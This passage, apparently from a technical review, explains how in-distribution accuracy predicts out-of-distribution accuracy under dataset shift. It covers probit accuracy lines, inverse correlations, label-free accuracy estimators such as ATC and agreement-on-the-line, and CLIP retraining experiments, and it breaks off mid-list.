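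The two accuracies form a straight line when plotted against each other only after a rescaling called the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy p is the number z such that a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the top of the range, where a gain of a few points removes a large share of the remaining errors.

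For CIFAR-10.2 the line has a slope of 0.77. Suppose one model scores 90% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-10.2, and a second model scores 95% on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 probits are 1.282 and 1.645, a difference of 0.363, so the predicted difference on CIFAR-10.2 is 0.77 × 0.363 = 0.280. Adding this to the first model's CIFAR-10.2 probit of 0.842 gives 1.122, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 87% for the second model.

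The table shows how well straight lines fitted. R² is the share of the variation in OOD probits that the line explains.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, different source) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (a repeat collection) | 0.996 | 219 |
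| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more CIFAR-10 images changed both accuracies but kept the network on the same line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which work very differently from neural networks, also fell on that line. Bounds of the Ben-David kind don't predict this pattern, since they only limit how far OOD accuracy can fall. In these experiments, accuracy on familiar data predicted OOD accuracy well, even though the two often differed a lot.

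The high R² values partly reflect the wide range of models, some of which were barely better than chance. Even with an R² of 0.99, the standard deviation of the scatter around the line is a tenth of the standard deviation of all the models' scores. A fit that close is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but I wouldn't expect it to separate two strong models half a point apart.

### Effective robustness and the missing slope

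A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. If the second model in the example scored 90% on CIFAR-10.2 instead of 87%, its effective robustness would be 3 points. A third model with 97% on CIFAR-10 and 90.4% on CIFAR-10.2 would be slightly more accurate on the new data, but its effective robustness would be about zero because the line predicts 90.4% for it. Researchers can use the measure to check whether a training method helps with a shift beyond raising ordinary accuracy.

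*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on changes of gradually increasing strength, found that larger models lost less accuracy. But in one family of models, the partial correlation between size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The larger models' advantage in that family therefore came from their higher in-distribution accuracy.

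Predicting a model's OOD accuracy requires the line's slope and intercept, which vary between shifts. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Miller and colleagues found a slope of 0.50 for one kind of noise and 0.29 for another. To fit a line, an evaluator needs the target accuracy of at least two models, which normally requires labelled target data, although some later methods use agreement between models instead. Anyone with labelled target data can test the models they have, so the line is more useful for choosing between models before any target labels exist, or for forecasting how a future model will do. A hospital can't use it to work out in advance how much accuracy a model will lose on its own patients.

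The line is also weak support for the similarity hypothesis. All the models on one plot are tested on the same two datasets, so a similarity measure computed from the inputs alone can't explain why some models do better than others. At most, it could help explain the line's slope and intercept.

### When a line should appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. In training, the inputs of class y are scattered around the point yμ in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Consider a linear classifier that answers with the sign of θ·x, where θ also has length 1. Its accuracies satisfy:

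probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × (θ·μ / σ) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ is tiny and the last term nearly vanishes. This leaves a line through the origin with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% ID accuracy has an OOD probit of 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15, or an accuracy of about 87.5%.

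The theory also shows that overall similarity can matter little. Let α = γ = 1 and β = 4σ, with 100,000 dimensions. Someone who knew Δ could then tell training inputs from new ones about 97% of the time. Yet by the paper's theorem, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have a 95% chance of scoring within about 0.6 points of that on the new data. Its accuracy would barely change because it hardly uses the direction in which the data shifted.

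This result assumes that the model θ is independent of the shift Δ. That assumption fails if an adversary who knows the models chooses a shift that reduces some models' accuracy far more than others'. It may also fail if the pretraining data contains information about the shift, which can lift a model above the line. Even with independence, the linear relationship can break down if the scatter of the inputs changes shape, because the change affects classifiers differently depending on which directions they rely on.

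Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images, meaning that it varied together across pixels in the same way. This is decent support for one part of the theory, but the theory covers linear classifiers on idealised data, and the paper doesn't explain why accuracies follow a line under fog but not under ordinary pixel noise.

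### Inverse correlations

The clearest exception in the original study was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would.

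Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found that ID and OOD accuracy can be negatively correlated on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies and made the negative correlation obvious. In some cases, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

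Earlier studies could easily miss the trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, and put all ten networks on one graph, the falling trends merged into a vertical band. Many studies also keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy, which excludes the ones that would reveal a trade-off.

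They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, an artificial test in which land and water backgrounds swap their association with the two classes of bird. In another, models sorted research abstracts into 172 subject categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. The second result is more worrying because nobody designed that shift to mislead a model.

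Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives a rising line. With larger shifts, models of similar ID accuracy first spread out in OOD accuracy and then show an inverse correlation, and under the most severe shifts no model does well. They call this ordering informal and say that one can't know beforehand where a new task falls on it. They also say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are, so their results show that a rising line isn't universal but not that it is unusual.

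### How label noise can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe one way in which the correlation can turn negative. It needs wrong labels in the training data and "nuisance" features, which have no real bearing on the label. The argument runs as follows:

1. A few signal features determine the true label. They can't explain a training example whose label is wrong.
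2. A model trained until it makes no training errors must fit the wrong labels anyway, so it uses nuisance features to memorise them.
3. On ID data, the nuisance features vary much as they did in training. Their effects on the model's score partly cancel, so the model can still be accurate.
4. If a shift moves many nuisance features against the model's weights, their effects add up instead and can outweigh the signal.
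5. A larger training set helps the model learn the signal, which raises ID accuracy. But it also contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the model relies on more nuisance features and its OOD accuracy falls.

For a linear classifier, the paper proves that a shift flips a positive prediction with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

k is the number of nuisance features the model uses, and their weights lie between τ and M in size. γ measures how far the shift moves these features against the weights on average, σ measures the shift's random variation, and C is the largest score before the shift. (γ and σ have different meanings in the theory of the line.) If τ = 0.5, M = 1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the chance of a flip is at least about 20% with 20 nuisance features and at least about 93% with 100.

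Spurious correlations can create the same problem when there are few true nuisance features. A spurious feature, such as colour, is often easier to learn than the real signal. A model that relies on it can then use the harder features, which should have determined the label, to memorise noise.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this on a coloured version of the MNIST digits, where the task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not. Colour was tied to the label for 35% of the digits in one part of the training data, 70% in another, and only 10% in the OOD test data. They added label noise by flipping some of the training labels, but left the OOD test labels unchanged. They then trained networks of many widths until training error was zero. With little label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together across the networks, but with more noise the correlation became negative.

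They then fine-tuned about 400 networks on satellite images. They had paired types of object with regions of the world, and in 90% of the training images the object's type matched the region. In the noisy version, each label had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The OOD images came from a later period.

| Training labels | Region tied to label | Fit to the training data | ID–OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
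| Clean | Yes | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Yes | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The imperfect fits came from stopping training early, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complex solutions) or narrower networks. Early stopping therefore restored the positive relationship, but in a weaker form. When the researchers kept the noise but removed the link between region and label, the correlation was close to zero. So on these images, neither noise nor a spurious correlation alone produced a negative line.

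These experiments used quite extreme conditions. Few developers would knowingly train on data with a 50% corruption rate, or keep training until the model had memorised all of it. The paper's simulations with artificial data used a milder 20% noise rate, and larger datasets still raised ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. However, the researchers built the shift in those simulations from each trained model's own weights, so that it always worked against the model. Miller and colleagues' theory excludes this kind of dependence. The correlation turned positive again as the shift became closer to perpendicular to the weights.

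### Subsets hidden by the average

As in-distribution accuracy improves, accuracy on a whole out-of-distribution test set can rise even though it falls on most of the examples. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 68% on 77% of the test images and rises from 60% to 80% on the rest, overall accuracy rises from 67.7% to 70.8%.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in standard test sets. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which models classified each OOD example correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. They checked each subset on models they hadn't used to find it.

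On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. This subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded photographs were more like the training data. The size of the effect varied a lot between datasets. In a set of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 had only 250 of 3,929 images.

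A search over so many subsets is bound to find unusual ones, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets aren't just the hardest images. The reversal also held, though with a different strength, when the models used for the search and the check came from separate architecture families. I find this fairly convincing evidence that the subsets reflect something models share. However, OODSelect can't predict these subsets, because it needs labelled OOD data and the results of many models to find them.

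Selecting examples by their similarity to the training data didn't find these subsets either. Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to pick out the OOD examples whose embeddings were farthest from those of the ID examples. Accuracy on these distant examples often still correlated positively with ID accuracy. For instance, the correlation was 0.52 on ten pictures from the artistic-styles set. Distance doesn't show whether a feature that helped in training will lead to a wrong prediction on a particular image.

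It is less clear how much of the original line is due to averaging. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint that the positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different kinds of example, but in the published abstract they say only that it can be. The published wording fits the evidence better because the reversed subset was small in some datasets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that a test set showing a strong positive line is unsuitable for measuring reliance on spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift would expose that reliance and show that the line should then disappear. Most of the leading test sets they examined still show it. This is a good reason not to treat high scores on those sets as proof that a model ignores spurious features.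 The result is weaker evidence of how often the line holds in practice, because a test set chosen to expose spurious features may not be typical of the shifts that models meet in use.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining makes the distinction between ID and OOD less clear, so Miller and colleagues used "ID" only for the data of the specific task. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were on the same line as models trained from scratch, but had higher accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning were also off the usual line, with a smaller gap between their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. CLIP models used without fine-tuning were slightly above the usual line.

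The search for reversed subsets gave a more ambiguous result for models trained on both images and text. Without fine-tuning, their accuracy on the ID examples correlated with their accuracy on the reversed subsets at between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Those models hadn't been trained specifically on either group of images, so both groups may have been OOD for them, or both may have been in their web-scale training data.

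For language models, researchers usually compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a lower value is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses across more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They found that losses on two datasets x and y generally follow a curve called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

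E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a type of model can reach on the two datasets given its training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve fit most models well, but less well early in training, when losses were high. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports that curves of this type predicted loss well even at 20 times the largest amount of computation used to fit them.

A model can have a predictable loss without being useful. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, one family of models never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. The networks they trained themselves were also small by current standards, with around 420 million parameters in the main ones.

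Newer work on language models often uses ID performance as the baseline for judging other predictors. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested measures of how a model's internal vectors are arranged. One measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with loss on unfamiliar computer code, but adding it to a predictive regression did not improve the predictions, and the paper concludes that ID loss is the better predictor. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether models that do well on one OOD test set also do well on another. It first removes the effect of ID performance, which would otherwise account for much of the correlation.

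Mayilvahanan and colleagues also retrained models to see what changes the curve. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings they compared had almost no effect. Switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, changed the curve only slightly. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a moderate effect, and the training data had the largest. A curve fitted to models trained on one collection of text can therefore give wrong predictions for models trained on another.

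## Estimating accuracy without labels from the new data

Fitting an accuracy line for a new setting normally takes labelled target data, and labels are much harder to get than inputs. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays on file, but it needs radiologists to say what each one shows. Researchers have therefore built estimators that combine labelled source data with unlabelled target inputs, and a few that use source data alone. None can work for every shift, because inputs don't determine labels. Each relies on some regularity in how trained models behave.

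### Thresholding the model's confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence in its answer. The crudest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on the target inputs, which is often too high because networks can stay confident on unfamiliar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, uses labelled source data to decide how much confidence is enough:

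1. Run the model on held-out source examples, record its confidence on each, and measure its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source examples with confidence below t equals that error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target inputs. The share with confidence below t is the estimated target error.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten source images right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.78, the number of images below it equals the number of errors, though they needn't be the images the model got wrong. On ten target images the confidences are 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.48. Six exceed 0.78, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 78%. Another method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the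 source accuracy and gives 71%.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. In these tests, Garg and colleagues rescaled the probabilities on source data, then scored confidence by entropy instead of the largest probability.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat collections of ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
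| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

An estimate within one to three percentage points of the true accuracy is good enough for many decisions. ATC was still the best method on new subtypes, as when a class of dogs contains only breeds absent from training, but its estimates were off by an average of 11 or 18 points, too much to rely on them.

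A toy problem that Garg and colleagues analysed helps explain both results. Each input has a core feature that always indicates the right answer and a spurious one that usually does. As an illustration, suppose the core feature's strength is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 across the misleading inputs, where the two features conflict. The model follows the spurious feature whenever that strength is below 0.5, so it gets 40% of these inputs wrong. Its confidence is lowest near 0.5, where the features balance, and a confidence threshold that selects strengths from 0.3 to 0.7 also selects 40% of them. If misleading inputs increase from 10% to 60% of the data, the true error and ATC's estimate both rise from 4% to 24%.

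ATC estimates the total error correctly here because its mistakes cancel out. It misses the confident errors, where the core feature is between 0.1 and 0.3, but flags an equal number of hesitant correct answers, where the core feature is between 0.5 and 0.7. Under a different shift, the two groups can differ in size. If the core feature is weaker in the target, varying only between 0.1 and 0.6, and 60% of inputs are misleading, the true error is 48% but ATC estimates 36%.

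### Agreement, invariance and transport

Checking whether two models give the same answer requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of independently trained networks agreed on source and target data, and applied the same probit rescaling as for accuracy. When the target accuracies of many networks fell on a line against their source accuracies, their agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore fit the agreement line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

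For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet (a probit of 0.842), the agreement line predicts about 70.7% accuracy on the new images, while the accuracy line gives 68.7%. The match was worse for CIFAR-10.2, where the estimate for a model with 95% source accuracy would be about 4 points too high. Baek and colleagues report an average error of 2 points or less on datasets where the linear relationships hold.

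Agreement can also show that a forecast is unreliable before anyone labels the new data. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, source accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy, and source agreement explained only 23% of the variation in target agreement. Baek and colleagues could not fully explain why the accuracy and agreement lines match. The match appeared only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers also fall on the accuracy line, but their agreement follows different lines.

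Neighbourhood invariance needs only one model. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) made small random changes to each target input, such as rotating an image, and recorded the largest share of the altered copies that received the same label. If a model labels eight of ten altered copies of a photograph "cat" and two "dog", the photograph's score is 0.8. The model's score is the average over all target inputs. They found that this score correlated strongly with accuracy across more than 4,600 image and text models.

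The method assumes covariate shift and requires changes to the input that preserve its correct label, which rules out mirroring handwritten digits. A model that gave every input the same label would get a perfect invariance score, so the score is informative only among models that have learned something.

Confidence optimal transport pairs each target prediction with a label, using the labels in the same proportions as in the source data. The mismatch for each pair is one minus the probability that the model gave that label. The method chooses the pairing with the lowest average mismatch, and that average is the estimated error. Suppose half the source labels are A and half are B, and a model gives four target images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for A. Average confidence would put the error at 25%. Transport has to pair two of the images with B, with mismatches of 0.7 and 0.6, so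 its estimate is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4 = 40%. This correction helps if the target has the same mix of labels as the source, but it makes the estimate worse if all four images are A.

### Errors that leave no trace in the outputs

These estimators all work from the answers that models give, and some errors don't show there. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is always zero in training. The simplest linear fit is y = x₁. If x₂ varies in the target data, the model's errors grow with it, while its outputs stay exactly as they would be if x₂ were still zero. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, use an argument of this kind to motivate a method that also takes the inputs into account:

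1. Label the target inputs with the model's own predictions.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy on an equal number of source examples, and measure the distance between the two sets of weights.

This distance is called the projection norm, and a larger one predicts a higher error. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the projection norm explained 97% of the variation in error across datasets on average, compared with 94% for ATC. The improvement came mostly from the hardest datasets, where true error exceeded 40% and confidence methods often underestimated it. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures fell to 60% for the projection norm and 52% for ATC. The method also needs about a thousand target inputs. With 100, it explained 47% of the variation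 on CIFAR-100.

### Twenty-nine shifted datasets

Papers that introduce an estimator tend to test it on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. ODP-Bench, a comparison of ten methods by Yu and colleagues, covers a wider range of shifts across 29 datasets. For each dataset, the team computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for four methods and, in the last column, how many of the ten were effective.

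| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Invariance | Transport | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.980 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.844 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.357 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.796 | 2 |
| iWildCam (wildlife, new cameras) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.190 | 0 |
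| TerraInc (wildlife, new cameras) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.355 | −0.122 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 | −0.960 | 1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.922 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.786 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the benchmark's 29 datasets and ATC on 19. Plain transport was effective on 7, although a variant that applies a threshold to the transport costs was effective on 18. One of the ten methods, meta-distribution energy (MDE), had a negative correlation on 23 datasets, including −0.832 on corrupted CIFAR-10, where it would have counted as effective with its sign reversed. An average over all ten methods is therefore a poor measure of how predictable a dataset is.

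The size of the shift doesn't explain the pattern well. One method, neighbourhood invariance, got worse as corruptions became more severe. But in NICO++ the whole background of a photograph changes, for instance from grass to water, and nine methods still ranked its models well. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the change is mostly a covariate shift.

For the last three datasets in the table, they blame overconfidence caused by spurious correlations. In CelebA's training data, most of the people with blond hair are women and most of the men have black hair. The test set consists of blond men. A model that has learned to use sex as a clue predicts "not blond" with high confidence, so ATC counts the answer as correct. Methods based on agreement or invariance can miss the mistake too, because two networks that use the same clue agree, and small changes to the photograph don't alter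 the person's sex.

To check this explanation, the team applied five methods to one category at a time in PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles. Each of these test sets contains a single class, like the test set of blond men, but has no strong spurious correlation. The failure disappeared, with correlations between 0.737 and 0.878 for ATC and between 0.677 and 0.916 for agreement. This reasonably supports the explanation, though the two kinds of dataset also differ in other ways.

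The control left out the transport methods, whose failure has a simpler cause. Yu and colleagues note that these methods assume little change in label proportions, but every Waterbirds test image shows a waterbird. Suppose half the source labels are "waterbird" and the model gives every answer with full confidence. A perfect model labels every test image "waterbird", so the transport method has to pair half of the model's answers with "landbird" and estimates an error of 50%. A model that is right half the time produces the expected mix of labels, so its estimated error is zero. Better models therefore get higher error estimates, which is how a method that reaches 0.980 on one dataset can reach −0.960 on another.

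### Ranking models and forecasting an error rate

Ranking models is easier than forecasting their error rates because only the order has to be right. Few of the methods in ODP-Bench estimate accuracy directly. Even a high rank correlation may not identify the best model. In one NICO++ test, ATC's correlation was 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it rated highest. The overall correlation is higher because it includes weak models that are easy to rank.

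Turning a score into an accuracy estimate requires datasets on which the model's accuracy is already known. These are easy to make by corrupting labelled images, because a blurred photograph keeps its label. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used such datasets to estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, which is higher when a model is confident and spreads its answers over many classes. The norm is the sum of the singular values of a matrix with one row of class probabilities per input, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. For two inputs and two classes, it is 1 if the model confidently gives different answers, 0.71 if it confidently gives the same answer twice, and 0.5 if it gives each class a probability of one half for both inputs.

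When a single model was tested on many shifted datasets, a linear fit on the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for ATC. Results on real shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, also lay close to lines that Deng and colleagues had fitted to corrupted images. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had under 40% as many images as the most common one, because correct predictions are then spread unevenly across classes.

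Such a line can mislead when the real shift is of a different kind from the shifts used to fit it. Garg and colleagues fitted a line for difference of confidences on familiar subtypes of living things and applied it to new subtypes. The line cut the average gap from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had a gap of 10.2 without any fitting.

The ranking of methods also depends on the models and data used to test them, so someone choosing a method for a new problem has to guess which of the tested cases it resembles. On ImageNet-V2, Deng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.939 between the nuclear norm and accuracy, while ODP-Bench found 0.260 with a different collection of models. ATC scored 0.99 in both studies. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, however, Deng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.220 for ATC, compared with 0.939 for the nuclear norm.

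### Prediction from source data alone

A developer choosing between models before release may have no target data of any kind. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score for this situation. It compares a model's outputs on pairs of source images that belong together, either two ImageNet pictures of the same class or successive X-rays of the same patient, with its outputs on unrelated pairs:

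STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

SV is the average squared distance between the model's outputs for the two images in a matching pair, and AV is the same average for unrelated pairs. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to AV to avoid division by zero.) If SV is 0.2 and AV is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A high score means the model's outputs depend mainly on what the image shows rather than on incidental details such as the patient's position.

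Mahbub and Biswas derive a bound on the target error for images of class y:

P(error | y) ≤ 4(σ² + B)/γ² + 2Ld/γ

Here γ is the distance between the average outputs for class y and for the nearest other class, and σ² is the variance of the outputs for class y in that direction. The bound needs the following assumptions:

- Each input keeps its label probabilities, as in covariate shift.
- The source and target inputs are at most a distance d apart, measured by optimal transport.
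- The model's outputs change at most L times as fast as its inputs.
- Error rises with the spread within classes and falls with the distance between them.
- The direction that separates a class from its nearest rival in the source still matters in the target.
- The variance within a class grows by at most B, which is no more than 4Ld.

The bound doesn't provide a forecast because measuring d requires target data. It is also loose. Averaged over classes, its first term is roughly 4(1 − STAMP)/STAMP when B is small, which is already 0.97 for the highest score among the supervised X-ray models, 0.805. The theory treats matching pairs as independent draws from a class, which fits the ImageNet pairs but not successive X-rays of one patient. It gives a reason to expect lower errors with higher scores, but evidence for the ranking has to come from experiments.

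On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 across 27 models. It was at least 0.905 on four other image sets. The correlation on ObjectNet was still 0.949 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy.

The X-ray results are less impressive next to the obvious alternative. Across 44 models trained or adapted on NIH images, Mahbub and Biswas compared STAMP with each model's ordinary AUC on NIH data:

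| Predictor | VinDr-CXR | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| AUC on NIH data | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| ATC | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.229 | 0.380 |

Source AUC did about as well as STAMP. Both did poorly on RSNA, which tests only for pneumonia, while the scores covered 14 findings. A version of STAMP restricted to pneumonia reached 0.663 there. STAMP still adds some information, since its correlation on VinDr-CXR was 0.545 after controlling for source AUC. ATC did worse despite using target images, but this isn't a fair test of ATC because it estimates accuracy and these tests measured AUC.

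Another line of work looks for signs of failure in a network's embeddings of familiar images. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* (2025) reported that networks do worse on new classes if their embeddings of each training class occupy fewer dimensions. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller version in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, using networks that all scored between 88% and 95% on CIFAR-10. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its embeddings of unfamiliar classes. The dimension of the training-class embeddings strongly predicted the new classifier's performance, which CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted only weakly. They interpret this to mean that a heavily compressed network has kept only the features that its original classes required.

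They then compared older and newer versions of published ImageNet models. The newer versions had higher ImageNet accuracy, but the geometric rule usually predicted that the older ones would do better on other datasets. It was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. For the two largest vision transformers, only 5 of the rule's 18 predictions were correct.

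When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original classes, source accuracy became the best predictor and the link with compression no longer held. A developer who doesn't know whether a model will encounter new classes or corrupted images therefore can't tell whether to rely on source accuracy or compression.

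## Image models retrained without the most similar images

A correlation between similarity and accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other. An image model may do better on sketches that resemble its training images because the resemblance helps, or because those sketches are clear drawings of common objects, which are easier for any model. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the similar images from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on the same sketches. The sketches haven't changed, so a large fall in accuracy must come from the change in the training data.

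The main experiments of this kind use CLIP, which has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a violin", and choosing the closest.

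CLIP is far better than models trained on ImageNet at classifying the images in ImageNet-Sketch, about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's object classes. These drawings are OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but perhaps not for CLIP, whose web data include many drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,553 of the sketches (3.1%) have near duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, while 18 have them in ImageNet's training set.

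### Removing the closest images

The team measured the similarity of two images by comparing their embeddings in a pretrained CLIP model. They used the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in the web data. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those whose closest match had a similarity near 1.

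As a coarse first test of whether similarity was the cause, the researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a deduplicated version of the web data, which had 199 million, and retrained CLIP each time. Accuracy on sketches fell much faster when they removed the images closest to the sketches than when they removed images at random. When they removed the most distant images first, accuracy held up until only 100 million were left. Removing the closest images sometimes raised accuracy on two sets of digit images that look nothing like ImageNet, so the closest images weren't simply the best ones for every purpose.

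Similar images therefore do help, but this doesn't show how much of CLIP's lead over ImageNet models comes from them. For that, the team needed web data that were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. They defined a training set's similarity gap as the collection of its nearest-neighbour similarities, one for each test image, and matched the two gaps as follows:

1. For each sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
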